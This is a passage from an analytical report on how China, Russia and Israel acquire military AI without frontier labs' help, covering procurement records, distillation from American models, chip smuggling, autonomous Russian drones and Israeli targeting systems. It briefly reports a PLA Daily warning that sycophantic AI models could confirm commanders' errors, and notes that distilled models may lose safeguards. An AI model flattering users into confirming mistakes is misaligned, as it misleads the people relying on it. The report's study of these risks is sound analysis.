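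Probasco and colleagues saw a persistent Chinese effort to offset American strengths, especially at sea and in space. If they are right, China's demand for military AI depends partly on American military power, as the security dilemma would predict. Few of these projects need the best language model. Sonar analysis, face recognition and merging data from several sensors rely mainly on narrower techniques, for which good data and engineers matter more than a frontier lab.

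Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was testing many ideas cheaply and did not expect all of them to work. Many requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excluded some of the newest companies.

The collection leaves out classified purchases and major weapons. For this study, Probasco and colleagues also set aside most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and chips. They did not count requests by type because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so "persistent" is a judgement from reading the requests, not a measured share. Above all, a request shows only that some office wanted something. The team does not know which projects produced a working system, or whether any unit adopted one.

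### Who won the contracts

Contract awards are better evidence than requests, since a supplier has at least agreed to deliver. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 AI-related awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They counted 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about a fifth. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. For comparison, Anthropic's prototype agreement with the Pentagon alone had a ceiling of $200 million. Secret contracts would raise the Chinese total by an unknown amount.

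At least one award went to each of 1,560 organisations. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won two or more and found that nearly three-quarters were companies that declared no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010.

Still, eleven of the 15 largest contract winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, led by the electronics group CETC, the aerospace group CASC and the arms maker Norinco. The private share may also be overstated, because the researchers relied on companies' own disclosures and think many have hidden or informal links to the state. They could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused the private firms' success.

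Whether one company's refusal would stop the work may depend more on the number of bidders than on who owned them. In all, 3,789 organisations competed for these contracts, so if one Chinese company turned down a routine job, others would usually be willing to take it. By contrast, only a handful of Chinese labs make the best language models, but most of those labs publish their models' parameters, so the PLA can use the models without the labs' agreement.

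### Requests for DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM

The PLA has asked for several Chinese language models by name. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that specified DeepSeek models. Private companies had won most of the contracts to build the tools, perhaps because state-owned firms move more slowly. Dozens of documents are still a tiny fraction of the notices on a platform that carries around 25,000 a day.

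Reuters saw a dozen tenders for DeepSeek from 2025 but only one for Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The military has since named a wider range of models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes records that two US House committees published in November 2026. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives further examples from CSET's collection.

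| Date | Models named | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM, from the company Zhipu | Use on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | Cyber training, including "intelligent attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, flight-path analysis, image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
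| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Building software and AI agents on an isolated network | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | Cyber training | IANS |

In the medical request, the military would accept either DeepSeek or Qwen. This is direct evidence that one model can replace another for an ordinary task, at least among Chinese models. The May request, which was only a call for comments, named four model families and required all of them to work without an internet connection. A lab cannot switch off a model that runs offline or see what its users are doing with it.

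There is much less evidence of actual use. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relays a *South China Morning Post* report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models for non-combat work. Cheung and Lau cite a senior aircraft designer who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters and who said in 2025 that the design team was using DeepSeek. The designer works for a state-owned manufacturer, not the PLA. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system that runs on DeepSeek. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

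The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what was discussed. This is weak evidence of cooperation, and the PLA would not need Zhipu's help to run its open-weight models.

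### Learning from American models

The PLA can still depend on American labs when it uses Chinese models. One link is distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies commonly use this method to make cheaper models, but American labs object when competitors collect outputs from their models without permission, often through fake accounts, to copy abilities that were expensive to develop.

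Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked them and added about two dozen military-linked cases.

The clearest case comes from PLA Unit 96941, whose researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information and so could not rely on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for everyday work. Instead they had GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung 2026) quotes the researchers as finding no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters describes the unit as working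 on intelligence and cyber warfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for training a text classifier. One proposed use of the classifier was monitoring social media. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not sell access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. It added that a distilled model, meaning one trained on another model's outputs, may lose the original's safeguards.

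When Reuters published its review, GPT-3.5 was more than three years old and Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, was over two. Chinese developers had since released capable models of their own, so by 2026 the same researchers could probably have used a Chinese model as the teacher for either task. Cheung warns against taking comfort in the models' age. Chinese journals often publish work a year or two after researchers finish it, so the papers indicate only the minimum the PLA can do.

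The 80 papers and patents also cover different kinds of dependence. In a 2024 paper, PLA researchers used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then navigate and help select targets without a radio link. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for target recognition at sea. Reuters names no American model as the teacher in either case. According to Cheung, most distillation research for police and public security starts from Chinese models.

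Those Chinese models may have learned from American ones. Cheung describes a test in which a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences probed models' origins with prompts designed to trick them. Qwen-Max's output identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its creator. These answers are suggestive but not conclusive, because a model can also pick up those names from the large amount of text on the internet that Claude and ChatGPT wrote.

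Published research gives more direct evidence of how Chinese researchers train models on the output of American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a second Reuters review of more than 300 documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples to improve a version of Qwen. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on this method, called distillation, could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

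Nobody has shown how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Although Cheung is alarmed by distillation, he calls its role "not decisive".

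China rejects the American accusations, calling them a pursuit of AI "hegemonism", and argues that US firms have used similar methods. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, its officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments. Moonshot, the Chinese maker of Kimi, denied building its K3 model by distillation. In these replies, neither the Chinese government nor Moonshot addressed the published papers in which PLA researchers describe using GPT-3.5.

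A lab can't stop the PLA from learning from its models by turning down Pentagon work, because the PLA's researchers learned from ordinary commercial models. A lab that wants to keep its work from a rival military has to control who can use its products, detect large-scale copying, and decide what to publish. Anthropic had already barred Chinese customers, but researchers at the North University of China still used its model.

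### Llama and Nvidia chips

Users don't even need a fake account to get an open-weight model. The best-known example is Meta's Llama, which researchers linked to China's military were reportedly using by 2024. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools on a mixture of models, including foreign ones from Meta, OpenAI and the international project BigScience, and Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. This is an analyst's estimate, and it does not establish how well the tools worked.

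The PLA also wants American hardware. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced chips designed in the United States. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which the United States had barred from sale to China. It wanted them to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In 2024 another unit asked for time on a supercomputer that had to have Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, which would have let it use the chips without owning them.

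Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that the Chinese military does not need his company's chips and cannot rely on them for security reasons. The requests are evidence that the PLA has some interest in Nvidia's chips, but not that it depends on them. McFaul and Bresnick cannot say how many chips arrived, and they note that many procurement documents require Chinese technology. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters confirmed that PLA-linked groups were seeking and using chips from the Chinese electronics company Huawei, but could not verify Cheung's claim that the military was shifting towards domestic hardware.

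The military also benefits indirectly when civilian labs get American chips. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, so a PLA unit that runs those models on Huawei processors still benefits from American hardware. This dependence may be weakening. Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, works with Huawei chips and scored just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to CNAS (2026). Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that open publication also helps Chinese labs stay near the frontier despite a shortage of computing power, because wide adoption speeds up improvement. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen.

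Governments have more influence over chips than any AI lab does. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license Nvidia's H200 for sale to China, and in November 2026 it announced tighter restrictions. Chinese teams can partly offset such restrictions through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A team can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it in training. But the team still needs advanced computing power to train and run its own models, and according to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

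### Doubts inside the Chinese military

Some Chinese military writers have reservations about AI. Cheung and Lau found specialists complaining that DeepSeek's large R1 model would not fit on small drones, and that the more compact V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other evaluators noted that response times were unstable and that tests were too small to support firm conclusions. An earlier CSET study (2024) found that Chinese experts worried about military data, sensors, network security and weak testing standards.

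Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, and found almost no support there for replacing commanders with AI. Articles insisting that a human commander keeps the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513.

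These counts come from keyword searches of a censored newspaper, so they measure what the leadership allows it to print rather than what officers believe. The counts are compatible with the procurement evidence, because a military can buy software to assist commanders while denying that the software will replace them. That denial may not hold in a war, because officers who receive recommendations faster than they can check them may keep the authority to decide without exercising much judgement.

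In June 2026, the *PLA Daily* also warned about AI models that endorse a user's errors (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). It said that in command and intelligence work, such models could confirm choices commanders had already made, and lead to miscalculation and unnecessary losses.

Lim thinks China's political system makes this kind of problem worse. Xi has removed five of the six officers he appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. A decision-support system that draws on their reports will give confident advice based on false information. Lim's argument applies much less to systems that use sonar or satellite images, which are among the PLA's most persistent requests.

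### Intent, pace and quality

The first premise of the inevitability argument, which concerns intent, holds up well for China. The PLA was publishing AI-related requests by January 2023, and it asked for Zhipu's language models in October 2024, the month before Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that, in the Pentagon's assessment, Beijing continued to invest in AI for drones, intelligence, decision-making and cyber operations in 2024. No single American lab's decision appears to have started this or could plausibly stop it. American policy as a whole may still affect how much military AI China wants and for what purpose, since many of the requests are aimed at American ships, submarines and satellites.

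China's pace depends more on American technology. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that observers generally put Chinese frontier AI about seven months behind America's. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House committee on China, argues that it is no longer safe to assume even a six-month gap in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

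Five months is close to the gap the committee says no longer holds, so the example is better evidence that the delay is short than that it has disappeared. It also gives a rough idea of what one lab's restraint can achieve. Anthropic kept a dangerous capability from the public, and an openly available substitute arrived within half a year. The substitute was also easier to misuse because, according to the committee, anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The delay would probably have been longer if Chinese developers had been unable to learn from American models or use American chips, but no available study estimates by how much.

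The quality of China's military AI is the hardest thing about it to judge from outside. CSET's researchers had no information on how the systems performed in tests or operations, and civilian benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether a model can track a submarine or advise a general. A strong language model could still fail the PLA if its data are poor or its users ignore its mistakes. Closer access to American models might improve the software, but it would not fix problems with the data, such as dishonest readiness reports from officers.

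## How has Russia built military AI under sanctions?

Russia has no labs near the frontier of AI, while China has several. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have also tried to cut Russia off from advanced electronics. If a military needs a frontier lab to use AI in combat, Russia should have struggled to do so.

A Russian government monitoring office at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, estimates that the country is three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Sokolov, *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*). By 2030, Russia's chip makers hope to master a manufacturing process that dates from 2011. In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) blames Moscow's foreign policy for the lag. The seizure of Crimea in 2014 isolated Russian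 academics just as AI research was taking off, and the 2022 invasion drove technical workers abroad.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the Russian government plans to apply AI models that others have developed rather than aim for the frontier. Its AI strategy, which it updated in 2024, names America and China as the leaders. The strategy sets a target of one exaflop of national computing capacity by 2030, or a billion billion calculations per second. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would provide that much at the precision usual in AI work.

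President Vladimir Putin wants more central control over AI. In November 2025 he announced an "AI headquarters" to direct the spread of generative AI through Russia's industries and regions, and called critical dependence on foreign AI systems unacceptable. A decree in February 2026 created a presidential commission on AI, whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. Its tasks include developing Russian language models and the chips and power supply to run them. Russian troops had been using AI-equipped drones and new targeting software for at least a year by then, so the military acquired them before either body existed.

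### How a drone finds and follows a target

Most attack drones in Ukraine need a pilot, who watches the drone's video and steers by radio. Jamming blocks both the radio link and satellite navigation, so Russian developers have added onboard software that can finish the flight alone. Russia.Post's *Frontline AI* describes "brains" for drones as the main focus of Russian AI innovation.

According to EurAsian Times, the V2U, a Russian attack drone, works out where it is by comparing pictures from its camera with stored images of the terrain. It uses a 14-megapixel camera, a laser rangefinder and a terrain map on a 100-gigabyte drive.

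The drone finds targets with a neural network trained on thousands of pictures of objects such as trucks. In each video frame, the network draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a category and a score between 0 and 1, such as "truck, 0.87". If the score passes a threshold that engineers chose before the flight, the software treats the object as a target. A tracking program then finds the same object in every new frame, and the autopilot steers to keep it centered in the picture until the drone hits it. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes an imagined attack that follows these steps.

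Lowering the threshold makes the drone miss fewer real targets but attack more wrong objects. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, ten of which are military trucks. If its network recognises nine of the trucks and mistakes 2% of the other objects for trucks, it will produce about 29 detections, of which only nine will be correct.

A human can remove much of this risk by choosing the target. Bondar describes this approach on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone with foam and plywood parts. The pilot locks on to an object in the video, and the software follows it by its contrast and motion, even if the radio link fails. The software doesn't need to distinguish a tank from a bus. Soldiers call this "last-mile" guidance. The drone becomes an autonomous weapon when the software also chooses the target.

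Neither version needs a frontier model. The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a family of vision models that the company Ultralytics released in 2020 for anyone to download. These models have between about 2 million and 140 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1. Models of YOLOv5's size can run on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars.

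Good pictures are harder to obtain, because the network has to recognise vehicles from above, in all seasons and under camouflage. Russia has been collecting them in combat. In 2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a database of drone strikes, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. The database combines video, flight data and strike results with each pilot's identity number, and the military uses the recordings to train AI models. Frontier labs could not easily supply a substitute for this data.

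### Did the V2U attack without an operator?

Outside experts took some time to accept that Russia had autonomous weapons in combat. In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024), Samuel Bendett found it difficult to tell whether the Russian military had used any AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. A year later, the Institute for the Study of War titled its report on both sides' drones *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

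By April 2026 Bondar thought Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Part of the evidence is that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had a Jetson Orin and software for recognising targets, but no modem or other means of communication. Those it intercepted in June and July had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have controlled them.

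A drone without a modem could still be flying to coordinates entered before launch, so judging its autonomy also requires looking at its recognition software and behaviour. Bondar describes a report from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But drones intercepted after that attack still had modems, so an operator may have directed it. Bondar also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

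Stronger evidence came from the city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian officers and investigators found that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Once it was close, its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, but it hit a wall on the way and exploded. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

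Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives the evidence for this conclusion. The drone was one of about six flying together, which had cameras but no antennas and were not sending radio signals. The Jetson module was unencrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images and the code, which they said showed what kinds of object the software could recognise.

Almost all of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in tighter sanctions. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, missing antennas, radio silence and readable code are hard to explain if a pilot was in control. The software's role was also narrower than the phrase "killer robot" implies, since the operators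 picked the petrol station and left only the choice of object to the software.

### The Lancet and its hit rate

The Lancet is Russia's best-known loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area before diving into a target and exploding. ZALA Aero, which has links to the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov, makes it. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7% by mid-2024, on roughly 2,800 strikes. Ruzic traces the figure to a January 2025 report by Army Recognition, a defence news site, and also cites LostArmour, an online tracker of strikes.

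The hit rate is therefore a Russian claim that no independent body has confirmed. Such counts rely heavily on videos that the attackers publish, and they have little reason to publish their misses. A hit also doesn't necessarily destroy the target.

Even an accurate hit rate for the Lancet would not show how much AI contributes, because nobody has published the rate without the software. Usually, a reconnaissance drone films a target, a person on the ground selects it, and the Lancet receives the coordinates and pictures. One operator said he could switch on an aid called "Ira" for the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA sells to civilian customers for inspecting energy infrastructure and spotting wildfires. Ukrainian specialists who studied ZALA's promotional video of a strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone thought a human had steered the Lancet.

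The Lancet costs an estimated $30,000 to $50,000, while the Molniya initially cost about $300. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched around 2,200 Molniya-2s but only about 400 Lancets. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic AI guidance, so the simplest kind of military AI is probably the kind Russia uses most.

### From drone video to artillery fire

Drones also find targets for artillery. Russian crews once did this with voice reports and manual calculations, which could take hours. A software package called Glaz/Groza ("Eye/Thunderstorm") has reduced the time to a few minutes. CSIS describes how it works:

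1. A drone pilot sees a target, places a crosshair on it and clicks once.
2. Glaz, an app on the pilot's controller, works out the target's coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a teammate's tablet.
3. Groza, the program on the tablet, shows the target on a map and calculates the range, direction and elevation for the gun from stored firing tables.
4. An officer sends these figures to the gun crew, which fires.
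5. The pilot moves the crosshair to where the shell landed, and Groza calculates a correction.

Very little of this requires AI. A person finds the target, and the rest is geometry and arithmetic. An army can therefore speed up its attacks enormously with ordinary software, which no AI company can withhold.

The developer of Glaz/Groza is unknown, which is common for software made by the volunteers and civilian engineers who support Russia's war. Pilot versions reached troops in early 2024, and by August 2025 the system was fairly widespread. Before that, many units had improvised with foreign consumer products. They marked targets in AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, until a version with hidden spyware began circulating. They shared live drone video on Discord, a chat service for gamers, and many kept using it after Moscow banned it in 2024.

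The Molniya also began in the workshops of civilian engineers and volunteers. The state paid for mass production only after the drone had proved effective in combat. By contrast, Kronshtadt, which depended on state contracts, advertised a drone that would command a swarm of ten smaller ones. Bondar found no evidence that the swarm ever reached the battlefield, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Russia's official efforts have also struggled. In early 2025 Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

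### Strong in vision, weak in language

Russian military writers rate their military's AI on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for basic research to 9 for a system proven in use. They put computer vision, signal analysis and the merging of sensor data at levels 6 to 9, but language processing at 1 to 3. These are the military's own estimates, so they may be too high for computer vision.

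There is demand for language tools in the Russian military despite the low score for language. When planning and running operations, commanders and their staffs spend more than 55% of their time drafting, presenting and approving documents. A good language model could help, but CSIS found no certified tool that the Russian military could use for this work.

CSIS expects the military to fill this gap with Russian models and open-weight ones such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. It also states that Russian developers already adapt such models for military use. But its most detailed evidence comes from civilian job advertisements, and it found no public sign of formal partnerships between Russia's large technology companies and the defence ministry. The evidence that Russia's military uses language models is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it uses computer vision, because investigators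 have recovered vision hardware and code from wreckage.

### How the chips reach Russia

Nvidia does not sell its Jetson Orin module in Russia, but Ukrainian specialists have found it in the Molniya and V2U drones, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 drone, and the new S-71M cruise missile, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). Ruzic reports that Lancets have also used smuggled Jetson modules. The presence of a module does not prove that a weapon uses AI. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that the module in the S-71M "may indicate" that the missile does.

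Markings on the missile's module showed it was made in March 2025, long after the export restrictions began. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia said resellers offer the module widely and the company cannot track each device. Nvidia described the module to Kramer as a consumer product for students, developers and start-ups.

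Bondar examined a Ukrainian database of parts from captured and destroyed Russian drones and counted 705 that could support AI. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI software, so many of these parts may have served other purposes. American companies made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total. China matters more as a supply route, since Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through it.

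Larger chips also reach Russia. According to reports in 2024, Indian companies had sent Russia servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, which was legal in India. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers advertised a machine that could hold 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, although the United States bans their export to Russia. Sokolov doubts that Russia can obtain enough of this hardware to catch up.

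### What sanctions changed

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) took the Zaporizhzhia attack as evidence of how hard it is to deny technology to America's adversaries. Ruzic goes further and argues that scarcity made Russia more dangerous, because it had to choose cheap weapons, test them in combat and improve them within weeks. On this view, sanctions failed and also helped Russia find a better way to develop weapons.

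Ukraine's experience casts doubt on Ruzic's argument. Ukraine is not under sanctions and has Western support, but it has also turned to cheap drones with onboard AI. It has used Bumblebee drones, which received funding from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and can carry out the final stage of an attack autonomously, and it has tested drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Both armies face jamming, heavy losses and a shortage of soldiers, which probably explain the turn to autonomy better than sanctions do.

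Sanctions did affect other choices. The Molniya's designers used simple materials and civilian electronics partly because these are hard to restrict. Ruzic acknowledges that cutting off Western components disrupts Russian production and lowers quality. Sanctions hurt companies that build large, complicated drones more, and contributed to Kronshtadt's troubles. They have also held back Russia's data centres, which makes it harder to train large models. No available study estimates how many more drones Russia would have built without sanctions, or how much sooner.

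The Russian evidence strongly supports the claim that a military can get some kinds of AI without a frontier lab, namely target recognition, guidance for drones and missiles, and software for directing artillery. There is much less evidence on language models for intelligence analysis or planning, or on cyber attacks with advanced AI. Russia's arms programme for 2027 to 2036 calls for AI in its nuclear forces, but the plan does not show that the technology works.

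The evidence is weaker for the claim that another supplier steps in when one refuses. Nvidia refused to sell to Russia, but the military didn't need a competitor's product because it could buy Nvidia's Jetson modules from resellers. A Jetson, like an open-weight model, works for anyone who obtains it, whereas a lab that keeps a model on its own servers can still block users it identifies. Some Russian officials already use models hosted this way. In December 2025 the technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned Putin's human rights council that officials were relying on superior Western language models for daily tasks, and that this would leak state secrets.

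## How far does Israel's military rely on foreign technology firms?

Israel's military can buy American technology openly, unlike Russia, which has to obtain American chips through resellers. It also has skilled engineers, so it can choose what to build and what to rent. It built its own targeting software but has increasingly turned to American companies for storage, computing power and general-purpose language models. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, which gave outsiders a rare chance to see what a military at war loses when a supplier withdraws.

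### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used at least two decision-support systems to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) picks out buildings and facilities that militants may be using, and Lavender picks out people. Most public knowledge of both comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli sister publications. A former intelligence officer called the Gospel "a mass assassination factory", and The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites the publications' 2023 report that it generated targets "almost automatically".

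Lavender searches surveillance data about people in Gaza, such as their social connections and where they have been, for characteristics it has learned to associate with membership of a militant group. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel* reports that it gives each person a score from 1 to 100. Lavender marks anyone who scores above a threshold as a potential target, and an officer then decides whether to authorise a strike. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

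Lowering Lavender's threshold produces more targets and more mistakes, as it does with the recognition software in Russian drones. But Lavender's mistakes are harder to identify, because two intelligence officers may disagree about whether a man who often phones a militant is one himself, whereas a clear photograph can show whether an object is a truck.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham, reported that the Israeli army's system of that name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Abraham's sources said that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and did not require officers to check thoroughly why it had picked someone. One source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, according to an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). At that speed,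 one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks.

The army knew that Lavender had a 10% error rate, according to *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the *Guardian*. If this means that one in ten people marked was not a militant, the list included about 3,700 non-militants. The number of wrongful deaths may be different, because the army bombed many but not necessarily all of the people on the list, and the strikes also killed relatives and neighbours who were not on it.

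The Israeli military describes the process differently in a statement quoted in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (2025), an Associated Press investigation by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker. The military said that AI helps its analysts identify targets, which they then examine independently, together with high-ranking officers, weighing the military advantage against the harm to civilians. It also said that the tools produce targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and had often helped to minimise civilian casualties.

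In both accounts, software proposes targets and humans approve them. The accounts differ on how carefully the humans check and how often the software is wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) notes that +972's report rests on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, whom outsiders cannot question. The military declined to answer AP's detailed questions about its commercial AI. The accounts are also less contradictory than they look. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has still formally examined it, and Abraham's sources described the first weeks of the war, whereas the military was describing its procedures more than a year later.

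Israel did not need a frontier lab to build an AI targeting system. Mednick and colleagues report that it first tested one developed in-house in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### A language model from intercepted Arabic

Israel found it harder to build a large language model. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the military set up an intelligence team to explore how it could use such models. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a 2024 lecture in Tel Aviv that the early ambition was for AI agents to replace all intelligence officers, read everything Israel had collected every five minutes, and predict who the next terrorist would be.

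Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, made little progress with language models at first. +972 Magazine reports that OpenAI rejected the unit's request for direct access to its model and refused to let the unit install it on an internal system with no internet connection. Existing models also handled only the formal Arabic of books and news, not the dialects that Palestinians speak. The internet has hardly any transcripts of everyday speech, so the unit used its own intercepts. According to one source, it trained a model on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance of Palestinians under Israeli military rule. Even a call asking someone to come outside was useful, because it taught the model how people talk.

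Unit 8200 also lacked expertise in language models, which it gained from reservists called up after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It sought out people who had worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. One security source said they brought knowledge that only a very exclusive group of companies had possessed. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of its employees worked on the project during their reserve duty. Google said that what its employees do in reserve service "is not connected to Google".

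A company can refuse a contract and keep its model's parameters secret, but it cannot easily stop employees like these reservists from using what they know when their country calls them up. Unit 8200 owned its model and supplied the data, but some of the skill used to build it came from the private sector, including foreign firms.

OpenAI's refusal to give Unit 8200 a private copy of its model probably slowed the unit's project, though nobody has shown by how much. The unit would have needed data on dialects even with OpenAI's help. It was still training its own model in the second half of 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release, and in March 2025 it was unclear whether the army had put the model to use. After the refusal, the Israeli military was still able to buy access to OpenAI's models through the cloud service of Microsoft, OpenAI's main distributor.

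Much of what the army wanted did not need a large model. By 2025 Unit 8200 was already using smaller language models to transcribe calls, translate spoken Arabic into Hebrew and search for keywords. One such model looked for words that suggested "troublemaking", and the army used others to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during raids. Intelligence sources told +972 that these tools, combined with mass surveillance, had significantly increased the number of arrests in the West Bank. Commanders there could now read translated intercepts themselves and choose suspects from lists that kept growing. The sources thought the scale of the arrests mattered more than the accuracy of the models. A better model from a frontier lab would do little to reduce the number of arrests and might increase it.

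### What the military rented

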